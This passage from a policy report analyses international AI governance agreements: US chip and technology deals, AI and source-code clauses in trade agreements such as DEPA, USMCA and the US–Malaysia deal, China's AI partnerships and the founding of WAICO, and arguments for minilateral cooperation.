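Bean still considers the group better placed than other plurilateral efforts. The group's growth also weakens the criticism that it is exclusionary. India was not a member at the launch but joined within about ten weeks, and Costa Rica and the Philippines are now members too. But Washington has not published criteria for becoming "trusted", so outsiders cannot know what they would have to do to join.

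Some of the criticism concerns how the United States decides whom to trust. According to ServerNews' summary, The Wall Street Journal noted that Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale of a stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, and that investors including some from the UAE had announced plans to put $500 million into it. This could be seen as a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the money influenced the chip decision, which the UAE's military help could also explain. Published criteria for export status would make such suspicions easier to test.

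Defenders of the deals can reasonably argue that the agreements with Japan and South Korea don't need to repeat the safety work of the Network of testing institutes, since both countries and the United States belong to it. That argument doesn't apply to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are building some of the largest data centres outside the United States but are not members. The chip licences would have been a good opportunity to add safety requirements, such as having operators report serious AI incidents as well as missing chips.

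### Do the deals refer to, substitute for or undercut wider forums?

The deals hardly refer to wider forums. The Japanese memorandum mentions work in standards bodies, but only for telecommunications. The OECD attended the first Pax Silica summit as a guest, but its AI principles appear in neither of the group's texts. The partnerships between testing institutes could contribute to the Network, but the memoranda do not provide for this.

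The Gulf arrangements partly *substitute for* a wider forum on chip security. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments coordinate export controls, could in principle agree on common conditions for selling advanced AI chips. It has not done so, and Russia can block new rules because the arrangement works by consensus. Washington instead attaches its own conditions to each sale. Pax Silica might eventually substitute for wider forums on supply chains, and its members also want to address dumping, which World Trade Organization rules already cover. It is not yet a substitute because its members have published intentions but no rules.

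Washington's opposition to UN work on AI is the strongest sign of *undercutting* among the agreements considered so far, but it reflects American policy more than the deals themselves. None of the texts forbids a partner from supporting a UN body. The vote on the scientific panel came after all four bilateral arrangements, and Japan, South Korea, the UAE and Saudi Arabia did not join the United States in voting against it. The June 2026 statement is newer, and one sign of its effect would be signatories citing "pro-growth" regulation as a reason to reject common texts at the next Global Dialogue.

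## AI clauses in trade and digital economy agreements

Trade agreements are treaties, so they usually create legal duties, unlike the technology deals that the United States signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea. A few trade agreements now contain clauses on AI, but a treaty's legal force adds little when governments have only agreed to make an effort.

*How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, by Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, identifies the free trade agreement that China and Mauritius signed in 2019 as the first to mention AI. Such mentions are still rare. *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that 2.5% of trade agreements referred to AI in early 2025. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) cites a World Trade Organization (WTO) figure of 2% for October 2025. The lower figure does not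 show a decline, because the WTO also counts digital economy agreements, which deal with data, electronic payments and online sales instead of tariffs.

### The AI article in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024. Article 8.2 covers AI in the *Text of the DEPA* published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. In the first half of the article, the governments "recognise" that AI is spreading and that ethical frameworks for it matter, and they "acknowledge the benefits" of aligning those frameworks internationally, but these statements don't require them to act.

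The second half contains two duties. The governments "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. When they adopt such frameworks, they "shall endeavour to take into consideration internationally recognised principles or guidelines". "Shall" makes both duties legally binding, but "endeavour" means the governments only have to try. The second duty is even weaker because a government may consider the principles and then reject them.

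Suppose Chile adopted an AI law that gave people no right to an explanation, and New Zealand complained that the law ignored the principle of explainability. Chile would probably win by answering that its officials had read the relevant guidelines and decided not to follow them.

New Zealand could at least bring the case, because DEPA's arbitration procedure covers the AI article. The annex of exclusions lists only four articles, on digital products, encryption, cross-border data and the location of computers. The governments therefore accepted arbitration on AI, where they had promised little, but not on data, which is more likely to cause a dispute.

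The DEPA governments could have written a firmer AI clause. Elsewhere in the agreement, each government "shall adopt or maintain laws or regulations" against fraudulent and misleading conduct towards online shoppers. That is a binding duty to regulate, and an outsider can check compliance by looking for the law. But the governments already had consumer laws in 2020, while few countries had any law on AI.

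### Australia, Britain and Singapore

The lawyers Kushe and Mugdha credit the Australia–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement of 2020 with the first separate article on AI in a trade agreement. The members of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) signed their treaty two months earlier, but it took effect slightly later, so the claim holds only if one goes by the date of entry into force. Kushe and Mugdha consider the Australia–Singapore article typical of later ones, in which governments promise their best efforts to cooperate, exchange information or promote responsible use, but accept no obligation that a partner could enforce.

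Countries tend to arrange practical cooperation through separate memoranda, as Britain's treaty with Singapore shows. Under the UK government's *UK-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), the two countries may cooperate through memoranda of understanding, joint projects or international forums. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) also lets its members put the details of cooperation into separate memoranda. In November 2024, Britain and Singapore signed a memorandum to work together on AI safety, which they could have done without the treaty.

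### The ban on demanding source code

Trade agreements are much firmer about what governments may not do to software companies. Companies feared that governments would demand their source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to local competitors.

Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) explains that Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), signed in 2018, bars governments from requiring access to source code, or to the algorithms written in it, as a condition for importing, selling, using or distributing the software. The article has an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation or proceeding, as long as they protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

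Imagine that an American company sells Canadian clinics an AI model that ranks patients by urgency, and a Canadian regulator suspects that it underrates chest pain in women. The regulator has several options:

- **Require code from every supplier before sale.** The article forbids this, because access to the code would be a condition of selling the product.
- **Open an inquiry into this model after complaints, and demand the code.** The exception allows this.
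- **Inspect the code every year, without a complaint.** This is where readings of the article differ.
- **Run the model on invented patients and compare the rankings.** The ban probably does not apply, because nobody has to hand over code.

The regulator could argue that a yearly check of one named product qualifies as a specific "inspection" or "examination", which the exception also lists. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, fears a narrower reading under which regulators get access only after somebody has documented harm. Regulators might then be unable to investigate, since it can be hard to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. The group also objects that the article limits audits by independent outsiders. Brookings is less concerned, arguing that the exceptions in such agreements leave governments room to protect consumers and privacy. No government is known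 to have brought a case under article 19.16, so both readings remain open.

If the buyer is a public hospital, the regulator has another way to get access to the code. USMCA's digital chapter excludes government procurement, so the hospital could ask for that access in its purchase contract.

A language model's code is fairly short, and its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Article 19.16, negotiated in 2018, does not mention weights, and Kushe and Mugdha found the same omission across trade agreements generally. A regulator could argue that weights are data and fall outside the ban. The company could reply that weights are part of the algorithm because the code is incomplete without them. The three governments could settle this in the current review of USMCA. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on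 source code and model weights among the possible changes, but ICPA had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government texts.

The ban is therefore a smaller obstacle to safety testing than it first appears. The American and British institutes tested Claude and o1 in 2024 by giving the models tasks and recording the results. A law requiring such tests before release would probably be compatible with article 19.16. The ban matters more for conventional software, such as a program that scores benefit claims by fixed rules, where reading the code may be the quickest way to find a fault.

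### What Malaysia promised Washington

President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a reciprocal trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, and the White House (2025) published the text. None of its articles mentions AI, but several would affect it.

Article 3.3 of the US trade deal with Malaysia says Malaysia "shall consult" Washington before it signs any new "digital trade agreement with another country that jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", but the United States makes no equivalent promise.

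The wording leaves it unclear whether the agreement or the other country must endanger "essential U.S. interests." If it is the agreement, Malaysia would have to consult only about agreements with harmful terms. If it is the country, any digital agreement with China might require consultation, even one about electronic invoices. The text does not define "essential U.S. interests" or specify who identifies them.

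Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, played the clause down on the day of the signing, saying "It is just consultation" and that Malaysia did not need American approval (Malay Mail, 2025). The text requires consultation but not approval. A separate article gives the United States leverage in any such consultation. If Malaysia signs a new bilateral free trade agreement or "preferential economic agreement" with a country that jeopardises essential American interests, and talks do not resolve the problem, the United States may end the deal and restore its earlier tariff. Either side can also leave for any reason on 180 days' notice.

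The agreement's ban on forced disclosure binds only Malaysia and is broader than USMCA's. Malaysia may not make American companies hand over technology, source code "or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Model weights could easily count as proprietary knowledge, but the exception for regulators covers only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. On a literal reading, a Malaysian regulator investigating an American model could demand its code but not its weights, which would be more useful to the investigation. Other exceptions, including those for government procurement and financial supervision, could help a regulator in some cases.

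Malaysia must also follow unilateral US export controls, including those on AI chips, and keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. It must admit US goods that meet US standards without further conformity checks. That rule could benefit a hospital scanner with built-in AI, but not a model sold only as an online service, because such a model would not be a "good".

| Clause | Who has the duty | What an outsider could check | What a partner can do about a breach |
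|---|---|---|---|
| DEPA, AI article | All members | Whether a government made any attempt | Go to arbitration, with little to prove |
| USMCA, source code | All three countries | Whether a law makes access to code a condition of sale | Go to a dispute panel |
| US–Malaysia, consultation | Malaysia | Whether talks took place, if either side discloses them | Act under its own law, for example with tariffs |
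| US–Malaysia, source code and other knowledge | Malaysia | Whether Malaysia imposes such a condition | Act under its own law, for example with tariffs |

The Malaysian agreement is strongly binding and, in places, precise, but it gives no tribunal the authority to rule on compliance. Each government judges whether the other has complied. This favours the United States, because its tariffs can hurt Malaysia far more than Malaysia's can hurt the United States.

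These duties may never take effect. The agreement enters into force 60 days after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures. In July 2026 the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would consult members of parliament before Malaysia decided whether to ratify the agreement, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

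By then Malaysia had less to gain. The Star's *Trump’s new US tariff wall shakes up winners, losers lineup* (2026) reported that the US Supreme Court had ruled Trump's global tariffs illegal and that the administration was replacing them with others. The tariff that Washington threatened to restore was among those struck down. Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reported that on 1 December Johari warned that American tariffs on Malaysian goods could reach that level. He also asked Washington to take Malaysia's commitments into account, so Malaysia is using promises it has not ratified to bargain.

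### The South-East Asian agreement

Malaysia has since signed a much wider agreement, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), with the other ten members of ASEAN in Manila on 14 November 2026. According to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026), DEFA is ASEAN's first separate, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, and it has common rules on AI as well as data flows, payments and cybersecurity. *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026) adds that it covers source code.

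It is hard to say how strong those rules are, because the governments signed the agreement before publishing it. The text was still unavailable on 15 November, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The *DEFA* page of the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune reports that labour groups criticised the lack of transparency and asked for public consultations. Until the text is published, nobody outside the governments can tell whether the AI rules go beyond "shall endeavour", or whether the source-code clause lets regulators inspect a model.

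Singapore's trade ministry said the agreement would take effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. Some members have to approve it first. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that her country would need to ratify it.

Under DEFA, members that are ready can start a project and others can join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would keep ASEAN from moving at the pace of its slowest member. The arrangement also means that a binding agreement with 11 signatories could produce AI cooperation among only three or four of them.

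Nothing public suggests that Malaysia consulted the United States about DEFA or that the United States objected. Malaysia had no duty to consult, because its agreement with the United States was not in force. That agreement also exempts concessions under ASEAN agreements from its rule that any services concession Malaysia gives another country extends automatically to the United States.

### The WTO text

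The WTO would be the natural forum for worldwide rules on digital trade, but its members have not adopted any on AI or source code. A large group of them has negotiated on electronic commerce since 2019. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for firm rules on data, arguing that the right to regulate mattered more, according to the Financial Times' *Why AI and data might not belong in trade deals* (2023). The negotiators settled a text in July 2024 without rules on free data flows or source code. Adding it to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus, so a single member can block it. In December 2025, Kushe and Mugdha described the effort as stalled.

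American policy has reversed twice. The United States agreed to the source-code ban with Canada and Mexico in 2018, backed away from such rules at the WTO in 2023, and wrote a broader ban into the Malaysian agreement in 2025. Some of that reflects a change of president. But according to AEI's *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, came to emphasise AI as the reason for the retreat at the WTO. She wanted to keep "policy space" while governments worked out how to regulate AI.

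### Are trade agreements the best route to binding AI rules?

Kushe and Mugdha argue that, for now, two governments with similar aims can agree on AI rules sooner than a wider group can. AI products depend on chips, data and computing from many countries, and a product that is lawful in one market may break the rules in another. The OECD and G20 principles are not binding, and Kushe and Mugdha think a global AI treaty is improbable because the United States, the EU and China start from such different premises. If two governments' rules work, others can copy them, and a wider agreement could develop from there.

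They want much firmer clauses than today's. Each "shall endeavour" would come with a date by which it became a binding obligation. A standing committee would update technical definitions, so that governments would not have to renegotiate a treaty whenever the technology changed. Governments would also have to notify each other of AI safety incidents that could cross borders. That last idea is a good one, because a treaty could define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it. The United States and China did neither when they agreed on their channel in September 2026.

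The record so far is discouraging, though. Kushe and Mugdha count only 18 trade agreements with any provisions on AI, and most of the language is aspirational. Research that finds more tends to use a looser measure. Khorana and Mahate, for example, built an index of "AI-relevant" provisions in 16 agreements involving 50 countries. Its five categories are data privacy, cross-border data, open government, the location of computing and domestic data infrastructure. All of these matter to AI developers, but a country could score well without promising anything about how an AI model behaves.

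The pattern of soft duties and hard bans arises because trade negotiators work mainly to remove barriers for exporters, and a safety rule can look like a barrier. The Financial Times article set out the EU's long-standing objection that governments should not give up their ability to protect privacy in exchange for market access. AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, replied that AI raises real and difficult questions, but that they are no reason to stop negotiating on digital trade. Both can be right if negotiators keep the exceptions wide, though the Malaysian agreement shows that an exception can easily end up narrower than the ban it belongs to.

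The best evidence on the other side is DEPA's consumer clause, which shows that a trade agreement can oblige governments to protect people once they roughly agree on what the protection should be. They do not yet agree on that for AI. Kushe and Mugdha also do not discuss an alternative, the Council of Europe's convention. It is not yet in force, but it sets duties on human rights and democracy, which AI clauses in trade agreements seldom cover. Trade agreements seem better suited to narrower tasks, such as incident notices or recognising each other's tests.

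### How the clauses bear on wider forums

Unlike most of the memoranda, DEPA's AI article refers to wider forums in an operative paragraph. Its examples of recognised principles are explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. These closely match headings in the OECD's 2019 principles, though the article does not name the OECD. The Malaysian agreement contains a much firmer reference, though not about AI. It says both governments "shall support" a permanent WTO ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, a commitment that can be checked against how they vote.

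Small agreements have also served, or at least been proposed, as models for larger ones. In *DEFA Draft Text Suggestions* (2025), the EU-ASEAN Business Council urged ASEAN's negotiators to borrow from DEPA, two large Asia-Pacific trade agreements and the WTO's e-commerce talks. Whether they did will be clear only when ASEAN publishes the agreement's text.

The source-code bans, such as the one in force under USMCA, substitute for a WTO rule that members could have adopted but left out in 2024. The AI articles do not substitute for a wider rule, because the OECD's principles already serve the same purpose for more countries and in more detail.

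Article 3.3 of the Malaysian agreement comes closer to *undercutting* wider forums than any other clause considered so far. It would give Washington a chance to object before Malaysia joined a digital trade agreement that the United States disliked, and the other governments negotiating that agreement would know that Malaysia had a tariff at stake. The clause covers only trade agreements, so Malaysia could still sign a UN declaration on AI or the Council of Europe's convention without consulting Washington. It is not in force, and there is no known case of Malaysia changing its position because of it.

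USMCA's ban on requiring access to source code is in force and could also obstruct wider agreements. If a wider forum proposed that governments inspect the code of every advanced model before release, Canada, Mexico and the United States would have to amend USMCA before they could apply the proposal to one another's companies.

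## China's AI agreements with other countries

China has made AI agreements through political declarations, memoranda on joint centres and, since July 2026, a treaty that founds an international organisation, whereas the United States has made its recent AI promises mainly in technology and trade deals. China's agreements with France and Brazil have little in common, and Brazil signed the treaty while France did not.

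### The declaration with France

President Xi Jinping and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France. They pledged to take effective measures against AI's actual and potential risks and to strengthen global governance, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance* adds that they wanted rules that protect personal data and users' rights but are flexible enough to adapt as the technology changes. The pledges set no numerical target or deadline, so an outsider could not tell whether either side had kept them.

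The most concrete step was China's invitation to France to attend its World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, as Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024) notes. In February 2025 Xi sent a special representative to Macron's AI summit in Paris, according to China Daily (2025), and China signed the summit statement, which Britain and the United States declined to sign. China's joint declaration with France may have helped bring this about, but Trivium China's *Safe AI in the City of Lights* (2024) points out that China had already signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 without any such agreement with France. The two presidents cited their AI declaration again in the *Joint Statement Between the People’s Republic of China and the French Republic* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), but made no new promise on AI.

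The Chinese state newspaper Global Times presented the joint declaration by China and France as a model for other European countries and a challenge to American dominance (*China, France release joint declaration on AI governance*, 2024). France did not treat it as choosing a side. Less than five months later, Macron issued a declaration with Canada in which the two countries favour "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" (Government of Canada, 2024). The declaration with China uses nearly the same adjectives, "secure, reliable, and trustworthy AI" in Global Times' translation (*China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer*, 2024). But France and Canada also wrote that their cooperation "is based on shared values".

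### The centre with Brazil

Brazil and China made a general agreement on the digital economy before one on AI itself. In November 2024 China's National Data Administration and Brazil's Ministry of Communications agreed on the *Memorando de Entendimento sobre o Fortalecimento da Cooperação na Economia Digital* (2024). On 13 May 2025 China's planning commission and Brazil's industry ministry signed a memorandum on AI. Forum Macao's *Agreements between Brazil and China seek AI and digital economy cooperation* (2025) reports that this memorandum provides for talks on data sets, security risks and joint training of large models. Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* (2025) reports at least five areas of cooperation, including infrastructure and staff exchanges.

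The third step came on 5 July 2025, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva met Premier Li Qiang around the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. The two governments signed a memorandum to set up a China–Brazil centre for AI applications, according to Planalto's *With Chinese prime minister, Lula emphasizes excellent moment in bilateral relations* (2025). Lingua Sinica's *Activity Type*, a catalogue of Chinese AI agreements, lists the centre's goals as stronger foundations for AI development, open-source services, partnerships between industries, and training.

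| | France–China declaration | Brazil–China centre |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Measures against actual and potential risks; protection of data and users | Not among the stated goals, though the May 2025 memorandum covers security risks |
| Development | Recognised as a benefit that rules should leave room for | The whole purpose |
| The UN | Global governance of AI; the 2025 follow-up backs the UN's authority | Not among the stated goals |

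The Brazilian text is the more precise of the two, because an outsider can check whether a centre exists. Evidence that the centre is running is hard to find. The clearest follow-up is a planned laboratory for semi-arid farming, which would link Brazil's National Semi-arid Institute with China Agricultural University, according to bne IntelliNews' *Brazil opens door to Chinese AI investment while avoiding Belt and Road* (2025). Forum Macao also reports a joint declaration on a laboratory for mechanisation and AI in family farming, which may be the same project. Brazil has accepted Chinese help on AI but has stayed out of the Belt and Road, China's infrastructure programme.

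### How China describes the UN's role

China's official position is that governments should make global AI rules mainly through the UN. In September 2024 China and African governments agreed to build international governance frameworks "with the UN as the main channel", in the words of Lingua Sinica. Xi and Macron reaffirmed the UN's "authority and status" in their 2025 statement and asked for more representation of developing countries in every governance body.

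These two demands fit together because each country has one vote in the General Assembly and most members are developing countries, while China has no seat in the G7 or the Network of testing institutes. China also attaches conditions about sovereignty. At a summit in Tianjin in September 2025, members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security group, affirmed that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and promised to respect national sovereignty. Lingua Sinica interprets the promise about sovereignty as a preference for standards set by states over those that emphasise citizens.

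China's position also covers safety. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) calls for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair, and presents global cooperation as the only way to achieve this.

### How WAICO began

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, three weeks after the memorandum with Brazil. He warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

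| Region | Signed 16 July | Signed 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
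| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, according to Xinhua's report of that day.

WAICO is much larger than the Quad or the Network, and China says more countries are welcome. As with the smaller agreements, one government proposed it, hosts it and recruited most of the members from its existing partners. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted representatives of 102 countries and international organisations at the conference that followed the signing. Many of the governments attending had therefore probably chosen not to sign.

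### What the founding agreement contains

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and "global governance" on AI. It lists the agreement's aims but no duties for members. Xinhua (2026) reported three priorities. The first is to help developing countries build AI skills through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it and encourage open-source projects. The third is to support the UN, including its Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which governments agreed to create the UN's AI panel and Dialogue.

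According to the same report, the agreement has provisions on WAICO's organs, decision-making and membership, but the report does not describe them. The official accounts therefore leave unclear whether China would have more votes than Lesotho, or who pays for the secretariat.

Xinhua described WAICO as a platform for exchange whose members remain free to work with others, and said membership would not place "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. That wording leaves room for limits that members consider necessary. But nothing announced so far gives WAICO the power to inspect a model, fine a company or require a government to report an accident.

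The agreement still needs domestic approval. China's legislature (2026) was the first to ratify it, on 6 November. Vesti (2026) reported that Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. The Chinese and Russian announcements do not give the number of approvals needed for the agreement to take effect, and in November China still described WAICO as an organisation in preparation.

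China made the firmest promise around WAICO's launch. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) instead reports 5,000 research projects, which seems to be an error, since the article lists training separately and projects would cost far more. If the places went only to the 37 founding members other than China, each would get about 27 a year.

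### Did earlier agreements prepare the ground?

Brazil's three memoranda came before it signed the WAICO agreement, as did a February 2025 deal between Laos and the Chinese region of Guangxi for a joint AI centre. Lingua Sinica lists the centre as China's first such platform with a South-East Asian country. An existing China–BRICS AI centre co-organised a BRICS forum in Brazil in 2025, according to BRICS Brasil.

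The larger groups are a better test because they include countries that could have signed the WAICO agreement but did not. Nine of the SCO's ten members have signed. India, which attended the Tianjin summit, is not among the named signatories. Of the 53 African countries reported at the 2024 summit with China, 13 have signed. France has not signed, despite its declaration.

An AI agreement with China was not enough to bring a country into WAICO. General closeness to China may explain both why some countries made early agreements and why they later signed up to WAICO. Laos would probably have joined even without a centre in Vientiane. Other offers also mattered. India and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, had already joined Pax Silica and do not appear on WAICO's list. The bilateral deals probably helped governments present WAICO membership at home as the next step in practical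 cooperation, but no public evidence shows that any deal required them to join.

### A map of fifteen institutions

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other bodies and texts a month before the signing. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored how open each body is to new members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. They also scored its priorities:

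orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each item counts for up to one point, so the scale runs from −2 to +3.

| Body or text | Openness to members | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO (proposed) | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | 1.00 | +1.5 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| UN Dialogue and Panel | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Network of testing institutes | 0.25 | −1.0 |
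| Council of Europe convention | 0.40 | −1.5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines universal membership, no test of political values and a focus on development, so WAICO would fill a gap. Their scores support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. UNESCO's text is as open as WAICO, and its score is only one point away. The formula also has three positive items and two negative ones, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1, the same as UNESCO's. WAICO leans towards development, but the difference between it and the UN family depends partly on how the researchers built the scale.

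They also made three predictions that can now be checked against the list of signatories. They expected mostly developing countries to join, and that happened. They expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. They expected no political condition for entry, which fits the official summaries, although the membership clause itself would be needed to confirm it. These were safe predictions because China had already spent a year courting developing countries.

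### Supporter of the UN, or rival?

China presents WAICO as supporting the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and support for the UN is one of the three priorities. No WAICO founder voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, which is stronger evidence of support than any of these points.

Critics of WAICO start with its separation from the UN. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese outlet Caixin, called it a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". WAICO opened for signature nine days after the UN's first Global Dialogue ended, and it offers training and access to technology, which the UN also wants to help poorer countries obtain. China's Economic Daily (2026) defended WAICO as a response to fragmented governance in which developing countries have too little say. A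 new body could give those countries more say, but adding another organisation is not an obvious way to reduce fragmentation.

Both descriptions can be accurate, since a body outside the UN may still contribute to the UN's work. Guey and colleagues think WAICO most resembles "a caucus with an address", where developing countries would form a common position and take it to larger forums. That would sometimes make it useful to the UN and sometimes make it a source of bloc voting. They also warn that WAICO and the UN could compete for developing countries' loyalty.

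The claim that WAICO competes with Western-led groups is stronger. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts an open, China-led path with an American one built on export controls. Even so, several WAICO members also have ties to Western-led groups or governments. Kenya belongs to the Network of testing institutes. Malaysia has signed its trade deal with the United States but has not ratified it. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention, so its government evidently saw no conflict between them.

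### Promises compared with Western ones

China's declaration with France is about as weak as Britain's partnership with the French institute Inria, since neither sets a task specific enough to check. The centre China promised Brazil is closer to the joint test promised in the US–UK memorandum, because outsiders can check whether each promise was kept. But the American and British institutes completed their test within nine months, while the Brazilian centre has no comparable result.

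WAICO's closest Western counterpart in legal form is the Council of Europe convention, which is also a treaty. The convention had one ratification two years after opening for signature, while WAICO had at least two approvals in four months. Governments can move faster on WAICO because they are joining a forum, whereas parties to the convention take on duties about how AI affects human rights and democracy at home.

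None of the Chinese agreements yet substitutes for a wider forum. The Brazilian centre serves two countries' industries, and WAICO has not begun the training that might fill a gap in the UN's work. WAICO refers to the UN in its founding purposes and through the Global Digital Compact. Its link to the UN would become much stronger if it ran courses jointly with a UN agency or sent its findings to the scientific panel, but so far Xinhua reports only that members will "explore" cooperation with the UN.

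There is no evidence that WAICO has undercut the UN. The next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, will be an early chance to see whether WAICO's members bring a common text and are still willing to change it.

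## Whether small agreements help or hinder wider ones

Most of the AI agreements are too recent to show whether they will strengthen or weaken larger bodies. Governments have combined small and large agreements on trade and climate for much longer. Researchers in those fields have worked out how a small deal can lead to a wider one or prevent it, and in trade they have measured the effect.

### The case for starting small

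Moisés Naím made a well-known version of the argument in *Minilateralism* (2009), an essay in *Foreign Policy* magazine. He thought governments should stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree. For each problem, they should bring together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect, which he called the "magic number". The G20 accounts for 85% of the world economy and the 20 largest polluters for 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, so his number for both trade and climate was about 20. He accepted that countries left out would object, but replied that they could join later if they accepted the founders' rules, and that a small deal would give a wider one something to build on.

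The right number of countries depends on what one counts. For climate, Naím counted the countries that cause the problem, but for AIDS he counted those with the most deaths. For AI, the two methods could give a magic number of two or nearly 200. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading general-purpose models, but the risks fall on every country, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

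*Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), on the law blog Opinio Juris, criticized the debate over Naím's essay for nearly ignoring questions of law and norms. One such question is why a country that joins late should accept rules it did not help write.

Small groups had worked inside large institutions long before Naím's essay. In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, Kahler (1992) recalled that after 1945 the United States opposed bilateral deals in principle because it believed they gave strong countries more leverage over weak ones. It kept the conditions for joining the new trade and monetary systems low enough for poorer states to meet. Within the trade system, though, a few large economies often settled the main terms among themselves. Kahler called governance through such great-power collaboration "minilateralism". A small group inside a wide institution has to bring its results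 back to the other members, a step most of the AI agreements lack.

Falkner (2016), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, separates three arguments for small groups and finds limits to each.

The simplest argument for small groups is that they make bargaining easier. Fewer governments means fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike, and negotiators have less reason to posture behind closed doors. At the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, two weeks of talks among all the members failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short political accord, but only by avoiding the hardest question, how to divide the emission cuts. Falkner concludes that reducing the number of countries in a negotiation does not remove the conflicts between those that remain. The US–China incident channel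 has the same weakness, since the two governments agreed to create it without defining an incident.

A more ambitious argument is that small agreements can change what countries want by offering club benefits, which only members receive. Emission cuts help everyone, so each government is tempted to leave them to others. If a club offers its members benefits such as cheap technology or lower tariffs, outsiders have a reason to join, and members have a reason to keep the rules because the club can expel them. The world trade system grew in this way from 23 founding countries to 161 members by 2015.

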